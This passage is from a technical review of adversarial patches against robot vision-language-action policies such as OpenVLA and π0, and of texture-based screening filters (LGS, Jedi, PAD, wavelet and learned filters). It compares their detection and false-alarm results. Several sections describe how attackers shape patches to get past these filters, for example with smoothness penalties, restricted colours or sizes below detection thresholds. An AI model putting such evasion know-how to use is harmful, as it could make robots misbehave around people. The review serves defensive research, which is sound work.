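A patch can still work at low contrast, as Tae and Lee's attack on π0 showed. Zhang and colleagues prove that if no pixel changes by more than ε, no detail in band i can change by more than 2ⁱε. Tae and Lee's patch stayed within 10% of plain grey, so its detail in D1 could not exceed 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, a fifth of the checkerboard's. By comparison, an ordinary edge between a dark object with brightness 0.2 and a table with brightness 0.7 gives a detail of 0.5 when it falls inside a block. When testing their filter, Zhang and colleagues also made patches with lower amplitudes than ordinary image crops,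 and these still fooled a normally trained detector.

### The dispute over high frequencies

The idea that attacks are high-frequency is older than robot patches and comes from research on whole-image attacks, whose changes are too faint to notice. Many researchers therefore assumed the changes were fine noise, and some early defences that blurred or compressed the image seemed to confirm this.

Yin and colleagues measured the changes made to fool a normally trained model and found them spread roughly evenly over all frequencies. Such changes are high-frequency only in comparison with natural images, which consist mostly of low frequencies. Changes made to fool an adversarially trained model shifted towards low frequencies and resembled natural images. They concluded that removing fine detail can't be expected to stop a determined attacker, who could easily find errors at lower frequencies.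 They also warned that the statistics of an attack depend on how the attacker constructs it, which had already led to many false claims about detection.

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argued in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that the frequencies that matter in an attack depend on the dataset, and they rejected the high-frequency account. They calculated how strongly each frequency in an attack affects a model's output. For models trained on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, the high frequencies mattered most. For ImageNet, which has much larger photographs, and its reduced version TinyImageNet, the effect was concentrated in the low to middle frequencies, even with normal training. The difference persisted when they changed the model's architecture, the image size or the type of attack.

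They then removed 90% of the content in the lowest quarter of the frequency range from images and trained models on the result. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. They think the high-frequency account persisted because most of the experiments behind it used CIFAR-10.

Later studies give some support to both positions. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that the model matters as well as the dataset, and that attacks on a model biased towards low frequencies are concentrated at those frequencies. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) used wavelets on three datasets and four models, and found most of the changes in the upper part of the low-frequency range. None of the wavelets it tried could separate the changes completely from the image. However,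 the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) cites evidence that successful universal perturbations are mostly high-frequency. These are single patterns that fool a model on many different images, so they are the whole-image attacks most similar to patches.

None of this applies directly to patches on robots. OpenVLA's 224-pixel input is closer in size to ImageNet photographs than to CIFAR-10 images, so if Maiya and colleagues are right, attacks on such a model might use low and middle frequencies. But a whole-image change has to stay faint, while a patch can have any contrast the attacker likes, so different patterns may well work best for each.

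Physical attacks also differ greatly in their frequency content. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) compared four of them by Fourier entropy, which is higher when a pattern is spread over more frequencies. The values ranged from 4.5 for a laser beam to 16.5 for imitated wear and damage, with a cast shadow at 10.4. A filter tuned to the frequencies of one physical attack could easily miss another.

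### Distance and viewing angle

Suppose each square of a printed checkerboard is two pixels wide in a camera's image, which puts the pattern in D2. At twice the distance, each square is one pixel wide and the pattern moves to D1. At four times the distance, each pixel blends four squares into the same grey, and the pattern disappears from every band.

A wrist camera goes through this sequence in reverse as the arm reaches for an object. Moving from 80 cm to 25 cm from the print makes everything on it 3.2 times as large in the image, which shifts its detail more than one and a half bands towards the coarse end. Zhang and colleagues' filter checks several bands at once to allow for such shifts.

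The distances an attacker plans for also affect how much fine detail the pattern has. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, optimised the surface of a simulated mustard bottle to lure a gripper fitted with a wrist camera away from its target. Textures made only from distant views were simple and coarse, while those made only from close views were intricately detailed. The best method started with distant views and gradually moved closer, making the gripper miss its target in 81.8% of attempts. The miss rate was 75.4% when all distances were mixed from the start, and 69.4% when the method started close and moved away, because the later, coarser stages blurred the detail already in place.

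An attacker who wants a pattern to work throughout the arm's approach therefore has good reason to include both coarse and fine features. This could also help explain the broad spread that Zhang and colleagues measured, since they too optimised their patches over varied views, but they didn't test this.

Distance can weaken a patch as well as change its frequencies. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) used a phone to take 540 frames of a scene with a printed patch. The attacked detector's average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and false detections, rose from 60% at close range to 85% at 9 m. Either the loss of fine detail or the patch's smaller size in the image could explain this, and the test can't separate the two.

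Viewing a flat print at an angle compresses the pattern in one direction only, so some of its detail moves to a finer band and some stays where it was. Lee and colleagues made a flat patch to compare with their bottle. Its failure rate was 77% when the camera was almost directly above it and 44% at angles of 70° to 90°. The patch also shrinks in the image at such angles, so here too the drop has more than one possible cause.

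### Resizing, blur and printing

The Haar calculation shows what happens when software shrinks an image before a model receives it. Halving the width and height by averaging each block of four pixels discards D1 entirely. D2 then becomes the finest band of the smaller image, D3 the next, and so on. If a camera delivers an image 896 pixels wide and the software reduces it to OpenVLA's 224, the two finest bands are lost before the model processes anything. (Most resizing software uses more elaborate weights than a plain average, but the effect is similar.)

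Detail in those two bands can't help the attacker, because it never reaches the policy. An attacker who optimises a patch at 224 pixels will produce detail as fine as one pixel of the small image, or four pixels of the original. Once the lens has softened the edges, most of that detail will be in D3 or coarser bands of the camera's image. A filter that checks only D1 and D2 of the full image could miss a patch that would look very busy after resizing. A texture filter's thresholds therefore depend on the image size, and an operator who changes the camera or moves the filter to another stage of the pipeline will have to set them again.

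Camera blur has much the same effect. Poor focus and arm movement mix each pixel with its neighbours, which weakens the finest bands most. Printing adds further losses, because inks spread slightly and can't reproduce every colour on a screen. Attackers can prepare for this by including blur and colour changes among the variations they average over during optimisation. Fine detail that vanishes under slight blur then adds little to the average error, so the optimisation tends to produce coarser shapes. Attackers can also limit detail by design, as Liu and colleagues did with their patch of coloured cells.

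Many attackers who plan to print a patch also add a smoothness penalty. A common one is total variation, the sum of the brightness differences between all adjacent pixels. In the two 16-pixel grids used earlier to explain spatial frequency, adjacent pixels that differ do so by 160. The low-frequency grid has 4 such pairs, so its total variation is 640, while the high-frequency grid has 24, so its total is 3,840. With the penalty in place, the optimisation will keep the busier pattern only if it increases the model's error enough to outweigh the larger penalty. The attacker chooses how heavily the penalty counts, and so how smooth the patch becomes.

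It is hard to say how much each of these effects reduces the fine detail in a patch. Lee and colleagues tested printed objects on a real Fetch robot, with 30 attempts for each of four set-ups. The robot missed its target in 60% to 77% of attempts, compared with 81% to 85% in simulation. They attribute the drop to a combination of lighting, shadows and printing quality, but did not measure these separately. The drop was moderate, so the patterns mostly still worked without whatever the printer and camera removed.

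### Patches made for OpenVLA and π0

The evidence for robot policies so far is visual. Wang, Li and Xu showed patches made for OpenVLA and π0 and noted that those for π0 often look irregular, while those for OpenVLA look smoother and more natural. They offered this as a possible reason why a detector of unusual visual features caught π0's patches more easily. They published no frequency measurements and didn't explain why the two models would produce different patterns.

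Other observations are consistent with this. Wang, Li and Xu also tried a filter that detects steep local changes in brightness. For each of the three optimised attacks that worked on both models, the filter distinguished π0's patches from clean images better than it did the other model's. Earlier attacks on OpenVLA produced patches resembling robot joints, which also fits the pattern, since a recognisable joint needs larger shapes than random speckle does.

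If the difference is real, a texture filter that does well on π0's patches could do worse on OpenVLA's, even when the attacker hasn't tried to evade the filter. This would be fairly easy to test by running the wavelet measurement on a few dozen patches for each model, made with several attacks, and comparing the results with those for crops of cluttered workbenches at the resolution the robot uses.

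## How screening filters work, step by step

The main texture filters differ in what they score and how they handle a suspicious region. Some raise an alarm, while others alter the region before the policy receives the image. Most date from before 2025 and are no longer current, but later filters reuse many of their steps.

All seven filters below were designed and tested for image classifiers or object detectors, not for robots. The results in this section come from the inventors' own tests on fixed patches.

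Most of these filters try to repair the image, and papers on them usually report the vision model's accuracy on clean images with the filter on, rather than a false alarm rate. That accuracy can hide many false alarms. If a filter blacks out a patterned curtain and the classifier still recognises the dog in front of it, the accuracy doesn't change. The same mistake may cause a robot arm to fail, because the pattern could be on the object it has to pick up.

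### Local Gradient Smoothing: darkening sharp changes

The earliest of the seven comes from Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*. For each pixel, the filter measures how sharply the brightness changes in the horizontal direction a and the vertical direction b, and combines the two:

‖∇x‖ = √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²)

It rescales the result so that the smallest value in the image becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. It then averages these values, called g, over overlapping windows of 15 × 15 pixels. Where the average is 0.1 or less, the filter sets g to zero and leaves the pixels alone. Everywhere else it multiplies each pixel by

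1 − λg

where λ sets the strength and the product λg can't exceed 1. With λ = 2.3, the strongest setting, a pixel with g = 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, and any pixel with g above about 0.43 turns black. So despite its name, the filter darkens busy regions more than it smooths them.

Naseer and colleagues tested it on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with Inception v3, a standard classifier. They placed the patches near the border, where they were least likely to cover the main object. The table gives the share of photographs that the classifier labelled correctly:

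| Filter | No patch | Patch covering 2% | Patch covering 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 11% | 1% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing, λ = 2.3 | 71% | 71% | 69% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing, λ = 1.5 | 73% | 68% | 56% |
| Median filter on the whole image | 71% | 64% | 60% |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | 70% | 45% | 22% |

With the filter at its strongest setting, the patches did almost no harm, but accuracy on clean photographs fell by nearly five percentage points. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) mostly reproduced the results on fixed patches, then got past the filter with patches made by an attacker who knew about it.

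The method relies on important objects having few windows full of sharp changes, but printed labels, keyboards, woven fabric and leaves can have many. Rescaling causes another problem because the sharpest change in each image always counts as 1. The same tablecloth therefore gets a higher score in a scene with soft edges than next to a crisp black-and-white label, so taking a box with such a label off the table could make the filter start darkening the cloth.

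### Wavelet residuals: subtracting a smoothed copy

Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, built an alarm instead of a repair. Their filter uses wavelets to make a denoised copy S(x) of the image x and subtracts it from the original:

R = x − S(x)

The residual R is what the denoiser removed. In an ordinary photograph, this is mostly noise and traces of edges, while a patch leaves a compact block of strong values. A small neural network then classifies the residual as clean or attacked.

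Arvinte and colleagues trained the network on CIFAR-10 images with faint patches, in which no pixel differed from the original by more than 16 of the 255 brightness levels. They also added random noise to some of the clean training images, so that noise alone wouldn't set off the alarm. They then tested the network on patches of various strengths:

| Largest change to a pixel | Attacks that fooled the classifier | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% detection |
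|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 15.9% | 93.4% | 25.8% |
| 16 levels | 25.6% | 98.2% | 6.7% |
| 64 levels | 62.8% | 99.95% | 0.03% |
| No limit | 82.2% | 99.99% | 0.00% |

The network detected strong patches almost perfectly, even though it was trained only on faint ones. The faint patches were harder to detect, but they also fooled the classifier much less often. A printed patch belongs in the bottom row.

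Arvinte and colleagues expected the filter to miss very small patches, because a single altered pixel may leave almost nothing in the residual. They added a second test, which flags an image when the classifier's best score leads the second-best by less than a set margin. With a margin of 3, only two of 300 successful single-pixel attacks went unnoticed. This test would be hard to use on a robot. Neighbouring action bins in OpenVLA represent nearly the same movement, so close scores may be normal even without an attack.

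The averages in the table also assume that the patch lands in a random place. When an attacker without access to the filter tried many positions, only 8% of the images were safe at every position tried. Raising the margin to 8 protected about half of the images but resulted in a 17% false alarm rate. Even a low miss rate can produce a large gap between the average and worst case. If a detector misses 2% of placements and the misses are independent, it will catch all of 125 placements only 8% of the time.

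This filter works only if clean scenes contain no compact blocks of strong fine detail, but labels with small print and loudspeaker grilles are such blocks. CIFAR-10 images are so small that a keyboard would be little more than a grey smear, so the near-zero false alarm rates on them are poor evidence of how the filter would behave on a robot's camera images.

### The windowed cosine transform: fine detail on a flat surface

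The 8 × 8 pixel rule that Feng and colleagues tested in the CARLA simulator measures detail with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The transform describes each window as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, one for each combination of eight horizontal and eight vertical frequencies. The filter adds up the strengths of the 16 patterns with a high frequency in both directions.

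Fine vertical stripes vary only horizontally, so they add nothing to this sum. A barcode held straight would get a low score but could get a high one if tilted by 45 degrees.

The filter then decides what to black out:

1. It finds the edges in a depth map, which gives the distance to each point in the scene, and sets the score to zero in every window that contains one.
2. It smooths the scores with a median filter.
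3. It lowers a threshold in up to three steps until a connected region of at least 500 pixels stands out.
4. It blacks out the largest region if that region fills at least 70% of the rectangle around it, covers at least 3,000 pixels and has an average score of at least 300.

Without a patch, the object detector had a mean average precision (the average precision over all types of object) of 44.7%. Fixed patches reduced it to 19.3%. The cosine test raised it to 33.7%, recovering somewhat more than half of the loss, and did not lower precision on clean images. Feng and colleagues then added two colour tests, which recovered nearly all the rest and brought precision to 44.3%. One blacks out pixels surrounded by many different, strongly saturated hues. The other replaces any colour that is rare in the training images with the nearest common one. Much of the protection therefore depended on the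 garish colours of these particular patches.

A patch covering 5% of OpenVLA's 224 × 224 input has only about 2,500 pixels, so it would fall below the 3,000-pixel minimum and get through.

The depth map should help with foliage, since leaves produce depth edges almost everywhere if the sensor is sharp enough to detect them. It doesn't help with a page of text, a magazine cover or the label on a box, which are all flat, rectangular and finely printed. It helps little with a keyboard, whose keys stand only a few millimetres high. The filter relies on the assumption that such things don't fill a large part of the view, which is more reasonable on a simulated road than on a desk.

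### Jedi: varied pixel values

Jedi, which Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues published in 2023, looks for high local entropy. For a small window, the usual formula is

H = − Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the window's pixels that have a given value, and the sum runs over all the values that occur. In a window of 16 pixels, H is 0 bits if all the pixels are the same, 1 bit if half are black and half are white, and 4 bits if every pixel is different.

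Entropy doesn't depend on the order of the pixels, so a smooth gradient through 16 shades gets the full 4 bits, while a perfectly sharp barcode gets at most 1, though noise and blur would add some intermediate shades to the barcode in a real photograph. Jedi should therefore handle black print on white paper better than Local Gradient Smoothing does. Both are likely to handle foliage, food packaging and multicoloured fabric poorly.

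High-entropy windows rarely form a neat patch shape, so Jedi passes the map through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder has learned what patch masks look like, so it turns the scattered spots into a complete region. Jedi then inpaints that region, filling it in from its surroundings.

*SpaNN* (2025) gives the steps of a version that also raises an alarm:

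1. Compute the entropy around every pixel.
2. Set a threshold from this image's entropy values and from statistics of clean images, and discard everything below it.
3. Complete the remaining region with the autoencoder and apply a second threshold.
4. Inpaint the region.
5. Run the vision model on both the original and the repaired image, and raise the alarm if the predictions differ.

The last step prevents many false alarms. If the filter wrongly inpaints part of a tablecloth and the classifier gives the same label as before, there is no alarm. A robot's policy would need a looser rule, because the action values it outputs will probably change a little after any inpainting. Someone would have to decide how large a change counts as suspicious. The policy would also have to run twice for every image.

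Tarchoun and colleagues report that Jedi detected 90% of patches on average and recovered up to 94% of successful attacks. These figures give little information about false alarms. In *PAD*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) object that complicated textures cause errors in entropy filters, and that setting the threshold requires knowing how entropy is distributed in both clean images and patches. An operator can measure the entropy of clean images from their own robot, but not of patches they haven't seen yet.

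### PAD: a region that doesn't belong

Jing and colleagues designed PAD (patch-agnostic defence) to work without examples of attacks. A patch's content is unrelated to its surroundings, so neighbouring areas should reveal little about it. The patch also comes from a different source than the rest of the picture, so its image quality may differ.

The measure for the first idea is mutual information. It expresses how much the pixel values in one window reveal about the values in the next:

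I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is how often the values a and b occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs in its own window. PAD averages this over the windows above, below, left and right.

Jing and colleagues reason that a patch should have low mutual information with its surroundings, but their published formulas use the mutual information itself as the suspicion score, and the filter keeps the highest scores. This can still work, perhaps because mutual information between small windows rises with the variety of their pixel values, much as entropy does. For example, if two neighbouring windows have four pixels each and no value repeats within a window, each value in the first occurs together with exactly one value in the second. The formula then gives 2 bits, the maximum for four pixels, even if all the colours are random. Two plain windows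 give 0.

If so, PAD could react to some of the same textures as Jedi. Jing and colleagues, however, argue that PAD copes better with complicated backgrounds because neighbouring parts of a background remain related.

For the second idea, PAD saves the image again as a JPEG at several quality levels and measures how much each pixel changes. A region previously compressed at a different quality will change by a different amount. This suits a patch pasted into a digital image. When a camera photographs a printed patch, it compresses the paper and the table together, so much of the difference in compression history should disappear. The test may still react to fine detail in the print, because that is mainly what JPEG compression discards.

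PAD combines the two maps as a weighted sum and keeps only the scores above a fixed percentile of that image's scores. It then removes small specks and fills small holes. To get clean outlines, it runs the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network that divides a picture into regions. PAD blacks out every region that overlaps enough with the high-scoring areas.

A percentile threshold adapts to each image, but some pixels exceed it even when there is no patch. With a 95th-percentile cut-off, for example, the top 5% of pixels always go on to the next step. A clean image stays intact only if those pixels are scattered or don't match a whole region. A printed label on a plain box is likely to meet neither condition, because its high-scoring pixels are clustered and it has a clear outline. The segmentation step could then remove the whole label, or even the box.

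Jing and colleagues tested PAD on pictures of people with 11 different patches, including natural-looking ones, and report that it protected better than earlier defences. PAD needs no training of its own, which makes it easy to try on a robot.

### Adversarial Spectrum Defense: every wavelet band at once

Zhang and colleagues turned their measurements of patches into a filter that checks several wavelet bands. It converts the image to greyscale and applies the Haar transform. For each block it combines the horizontal, vertical and diagonal details into one strength, the square root of the sum of their squares. It then averages each strength with those of the eight surrounding blocks and flags the block if the result exceeds

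θᵢ = 2ⁱ⁻¹ θ, with θ = 0.17

for band i. The thresholds for D1, D2 and D3 are therefore 0.17, 0.34 and 0.68, which makes up for the doubling of the values from one band to the next. The filter enlarges the three masks to the size of the image, joins them and blurs everything inside.

The averaging step helps separate edges from textures. Suppose the earlier edge between a dark object and a table (brightness 0.2 against 0.7, a detail of 0.5) runs straight down the middle of a column of blocks. The blocks on either side are plain and have a strength of 0, so the average over nine blocks is 0.5/3, or 0.167, just under the threshold. In a fabric with one-pixel stripes of brightness 0.4 and 0.6, every block has a strength of 0.2, so the average is also 0.2, which is over the threshold. The filter therefore blurs the fabric but not the edge, although the edge has more than twice the contrast.

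A stronger edge, from 0.1 to 0.9, would average 0.27 and exceed the threshold too. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the filter includes very coarse bands, it can mistake the outline of a small object for a patch and remove the whole object. They are less worried about patterned T-shirts, because a detector can find a person without the pattern. But a robot choosing between two cans may need the printing on them. Blurring a can does less damage than covering it with a black rectangle, since it preserves the can's colour and rough shape, but it could still make the two labels impossible to tell apart.

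The main version of the filter runs alongside an adversarially trained object detector, so its results reflect both parts. An ordinary detector's average precision fell from 96.2% on clean images to 37.0% with a fixed patch on each person. Adding the filter alone raised precision on the patched images to 83.8%, and using the filter with the adversarially trained detector raised it to 93.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested videos of people wearing real adversarial clothing made to fool the ordinary detector. When the clothing's pattern was unrestricted, the filter alone raised average precision from 0.2% to 85.9%. When the pattern was restricted to four camouflage colours, average precision with the filter was only 19.0%. The restricted colours limit the contrast, so the pattern can get past the filter even if the attacker doesn't know the filter exists. The adversarially trained detector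 alone scored 99.0% and 100% on the two types of clothing, so the filter could add almost nothing.

The best version of the filter processes the image four times, with zero, one, two and three wavelet bands, and runs the detector on each result. It then merges the detector's boxes and removes duplicates. A robot can't easily do the same, because there is no obvious way to merge four different movements from its policy into one good movement. It would probably have to use the single-pass version.

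### Segment and Complete: learning what patches look like

Most of the filters so far start from a quantity that someone chose. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) instead trained a small U-Net, a neural network that labels every pixel of an image, to mark patch pixels directly. They first trained it on 55,000 attacked images they had made, which took about three hours on one graphics card. They then optimised patches to fool the U-Net itself and trained it on those as well, which took eight hours on ten cards for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

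The U-Net may find only part of a patch, so a second algorithm completes the shape. It tests every square of several sizes, from 25 to 125 pixels wide, and counts the pixels where the square differs from the U-Net's output. If that count divided by the square's area is at most γ, the algorithm covers the square.

Suppose a square patch is 100 pixels wide and the U-Net finds 8,000 of its 10,000 pixels, plus 500 pixels outside it. The disagreement is 2,000 + 500 = 2,500 pixels, or 25% of the patch's area. The algorithm starts with γ = 10%, which is too low to accept this match. If no other square matches either, it raises γ to 37% and covers the patch completely. The finished mask is guaranteed to cover the whole patch whenever the disagreement for the true patch is within γ.

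The algorithm can raise γ in up to 14 steps, to about 99.4%. At that value, a cluster of four wrongly marked pixels is enough to match a square 25 pixels wide. Many such squares contain the cluster, so the algorithm would black out an area about 48 pixels wide. The detector's mean average precision on clean COCO images stayed at 49.0%, so the U-Net evidently made few such mistakes there.

With fixed patches 100 pixels wide, the filter raised the detector's score from 14.4% to 45.0%. On xView, a set of overhead images, patches of the same size reduced the score from 27.2% to 5.3%, and the filter raised it to 23.2%.

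Liu, Levine and colleagues also tested the filter on photographs of real printed patches. They trained a separate U-Net on 873 photographs and tested it on 138 others, which showed patches the network hadn't trained on. The patch produced its intended false object in 11 of the 138 photographs (7.97%) without the filter and in 3 (2.17%) with it. The attack was weak to begin with because its makers had optimised the patches for other detectors, so this is only modest evidence that the filter works on printed patches.

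A learned filter relies on new patches resembling those in its training set and on clean objects looking different. Stickers, posters and colourful packaging probably look similar to patches. An operator could adapt a learned filter, unlike a fixed formula, by adding pictures of their workplace to the training set, but they would have to do this again when the workplace changes.

Even when a filter correctly finds a patch, blacking it out can cause an error. Liu, Levine and colleagues found that the object detector sometimes mistook the black square for a television, a traffic light or a suitcase. They suggest training the detector on images with random black squares, and a robot's policy might need similar training.

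### Assumptions and costs

Speed matters more for a robot than for a photo archive, because the filter has to finish before each movement. Zhang and colleagues timed Adversarial Spectrum Defense on one consumer graphics card (an RTX 3080). The detector alone took 22.5 milliseconds per image. The single-pass filter added 0.8 milliseconds, and the four-pass version added 34.3. OpenVLA takes about 170 milliseconds per action, so a single pass would hardly slow it down, but running the policy itself four times would take well over half a second. The table lists the computing steps for the other filters.

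| Filter | Quantity measured | What must hold in a clean scene | Training needed | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradient Smoothing | Sharpness of brightness changes | No important object is full of sharp edges (fails for print, keyboards, leaves) | None | One pass over the pixels |
| Wavelet residuals | Detail that denoising removes | No compact block of fine detail (fails for small print, grilles) | Small network, on attacked images | Denoising and a small network |
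| Windowed cosine transform | High frequencies in both directions | No large, flat, finely printed rectangle (fails for pages, labels, keyboards) | None, but thresholds fitted to data | One transform per window, plus a depth map |
| Jedi | Variety of pixel values | Few areas with many different values (fails for foliage, packaging, fabric) | Autoencoder and clean-image statistics | Entropy map, autoencoder and inpainting; a second model run for the alarm |
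| PAD | Mutual information and change after recompression | High scores don't fill a whole object (fails for labels on plain boxes) | None beyond an existing segmentation model | Comparison of all windows, several JPEG saves and a large segmentation model |
| Adversarial Spectrum Defense | Strength of detail in each wavelet band | No important area of strong texture (fails for striped fabric, printed cans) | None for the filter; the main version uses an adversarially trained detector | 0.8 ms, or 34.3 ms with four detector runs |
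| Segment and Complete | Resemblance to patches in the training set | Ordinary objects don't resemble those patches (may fail for stickers, posters) | U-Net, for hours on up to ten graphics cards | A small network and a quick search for squares |

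## Tests on fixed patches: detection and false alarms

Each team that invented a filter tested it on its own choice of images and patches, so we can't use those results to compare the filters. Later studies ran several filters on the same attacked images, some on photographs and one on frames from simulated robot trials. All the patches in these tests are fixed, which is the easy case for a filter.

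### Eleven defences on the same photographs

In August 2025, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared 11 defences against 13 kinds of attack. The paper proposes no filter of its own, but it promotes its collection of attacked images as training data. The researchers made 94 patches against 11 object detectors and pasted each one into 1,000 photographs. Most of the patches hide people, and the researchers put these on every person in the photograph. The main score is the detector's average precision in finding people after the filter has processed the image.

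The table shows results for Faster R-CNN, without a patch and with one from T-SEA, an attack designed to work on detectors the attacker doesn't have. It includes two filters not yet described. NutNet is a network trained to reproduce clean images, and it covers the parts of an image it reproduces badly. NAPGuard is an object detector trained to find patches.

| Filter | Precision, no patch | Precision, T-SEA patch |
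|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 43.7% |
| NutNet | 95.6% | 86.1% |
| NAPGuard | 96.9% | 85.9% |
| PAD | 96.8% | 84.7% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) | 92.8% | 74.2% |
| Jedi | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| Segment and Complete | 96.9% | 67.4% |

The result for LGS comes from a modified version of the filter. The published version darkens sharp changes in the image, but attackers now often optimise patches to be smooth, so darkening no longer removes them. The researchers therefore used LGS only to locate patches and then covered them completely, as they did with the other filters.

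The ranking also depends on the patch. Against AdvCloak, a rectangular patch, precision was 64.1% with NutNet, 59.0% with PAD, 35.2% with Jedi, 30.6% with LGS and 4.2% with Segment and Complete. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* retrained Segment and Complete's network on the new collection, leaving out AdvCloak, and precision against AdvCloak rose to 71.3%. So the network had mainly lacked varied examples. But more examples don't always help. Retraining NAPGuard on APRICOT, an older collection of photographed patches, lowered its result on AdvCloak from 52.2% to 43.9%.

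Some patches make the detector report a person who isn't there. PAD and NutNet stopped these completely on all six detectors tested. With Jedi, one detector's score for falsely reported people fell only from 35.4% to 19.3%.

PAD did less well on printed patches, and several other filters did better than it there. It often misidentified people as patches and covered them too. On clean photographs, a filter can lower precision only by covering the wrong thing. Averaged over the 11 detectors, precision on these photographs was 92.7% with no filter, 91.4% with PAD, 89.4% with NutNet, 87.9% with Jedi and 86.6% with LGS. These losses are a lower limit on the damage, because the score counts only people.

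### Harmless regions marked as patches

Jing, Wang and colleagues examined the masks themselves in *False Positives Matter* (AAAI 2026). They counted a patch as found if the filter's mask covered at least half of it. They counted an image as having a noticeable false region if the number of wrongly marked pixels was more than 10% of the number correctly marked. The table gives the range over three patches in photographs of people.

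| Filter | Patches found | Images with a noticeable false region | Marked pixels that were harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD | 55–71% | 88–93% | 57–62% |
| NutNet | 8–85% | 95–99.7% | 64–90% |
| Jedi | 0.3–7% | 2–15% | 59–80% |
| Segment and Complete | 0.4–4% | 3–6% | 3–7% |

PAD and NutNet, two of the best filters in the earlier comparison, marked harmless regions such as faces and shop windows in almost every picture. Jedi and Segment and Complete rarely did so, but they also found almost none of the patches.

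On street scenes containing patches of coloured noise, Jedi found every patch but also marked harmless regions in 99.8% of the images. PAD and NutNet also found every patch, and marked harmless regions in 98.2% and 100% of the images respectively. Because Jedi can miss nearly every patch in one collection and mark far too much in another, an operator can't assume that a threshold someone else chose will suit their own workplace.

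None of these percentages is a false alarm rate, because every image contained a patch. If a filter covers a nearby face as well as the patch, an alarm would still be correct even though the mask is wrong. The study also promotes a rival method that performed far better, using a multimodal language model to reason about what belongs in the scene. However, the study's lead author also invented PAD, which makes PAD's poor results easier to believe.

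In *RECLAIM*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran PAD on robot frames in LIBERO, with patches that filled about 5% of the image. PAD altered 11% of the image on average, and the overlap between its mask and the patch was 37.7% of their combined area. If these averages described a single frame, the mask would cover 4.4% of the image where the patch was and 6.6% where it wasn't. By this rough estimate, about 60% of the altered pixels would be harmless, almost exactly the share Jing and colleagues found in photographs. The wrongly altered area would be larger than the patch, and in a small workspace it could easily include the bowl or the gripper.

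### Jedi and LGS on robot frames

Wang, Li and Xu tested Jedi and LGS as alarms. For each attack and each LIBERO suite, they took 280 clean frames and 280 attacked ones, seven from each of 40 attempts, and calculated the AUROC. The table lists the mean over the four suites, with the worst suite in brackets. UMA is an attack that left OpenVLA with one success in 400 attempts.

| Patch | Jedi, OpenVLA | LGS, OpenVLA | Jedi, π0 | LGS, π0 |
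|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Hijack | 0.953 (0.849) | 0.931 (0.813) | 0.931 (0.754) | 1.000 (1.000) |
| UPA-RFAS | 0.929 (0.841) | 0.699 (0.289) | 0.971 (0.890) | 0.765 (0.412) |
| EDPA | 0.979 (0.936) | 0.445 (0.131) | 0.985 (0.941) | 0.765 (0.415) |
| UADA | 0.951 (0.830) | 0.752 (0.429) | – | – |
| UPA | 0.929 (0.841) | 0.699 (0.289) | – | – |
| TMA | 0.983 (0.941) | 0.379 (0.132) | – | – |
| UMA | 0.984 (0.944) | 0.458 (0.082) | – | – |

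For both filters, the OpenVLA entries for UPA-RFAS and UPA are identical to three decimal places. Different patches are very unlikely to produce four identical values, and the other detectors in the study have different values for the two attacks. One row is probably a copying error in the paper's first version (24 November 2026). Until a correction appears, it is safest to count the two rows as one result that could belong to either attack.

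Jedi did well on average, with means between 0.929 and 0.985. This may seem hard to square with the few patches it found in photographs, but the two tests ask for different things. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold or on whether the filter marked the right place, and LIBERO's simulated tables are much plainer than a busy street. (Neither filter did much better than chance against a picture of a second robot arm.)

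LGS was inconsistent. It separated π0's VLA-Hijack patches perfectly from clean frames but had a mean of only 0.379 on TMA. This may be partly because patches for OpenVLA tend to look smooth. A smooth patch can contain many different colours, which raises Jedi's entropy score, but few of the sharp changes that LGS measures.

### When clean frames look more suspicious

An AUROC below 0.5 means attacked frames tended to look less suspicious than clean ones. When a clean frame and a frame with a TMA patch were compared at random, the clean frame got the higher LGS score about 62% of the time. In the worst suite for UMA, it did so about 92% of the time. An alarm based on that score would mostly stop the robot when nothing was wrong.

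The way LGS rescales its measurements could produce this. Suppose the sharpest change in a clean frame has a strength of 0.4 and the grain of a wooden table has a strength of 0.1. LGS divides by the largest value, so the table scores 0.25. If a patch with a crisp border adds a change of 0.8, the same table scores only 0.125. The patch occupies a twentieth of the frame and lowers the score of everything else, so the frame's average can fall. Whether this happened depends on how the researchers turned the map of scores into one number. The patch could also have covered a busier part of the background.

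Inverting the score would raise the result for TMA from 0.379 to 0.621, but lower the result for VLA-Hijack from 0.931 to 0.069. The direction also changes between suites for the same attack. UADA's mean of 0.752 includes one suite at 0.429, so the other three must average 0.86. To choose the right direction, the operator would have to know in advance which attack was coming and what the scene would look like.

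### What an AUROC of 0.95 is worth

Wang, Li and Xu report false alarm rates at a fixed threshold only for their own detector, which compares the image with the robot's joint readings. For Jedi, a rough estimate is possible if the scores of clean and attacked frames follow two bell curves of equal width. The operator sets the threshold so that 1% of clean frames exceed it. The share of attacked frames that also exceed it is then:

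| AUROC | Corresponding Jedi result | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
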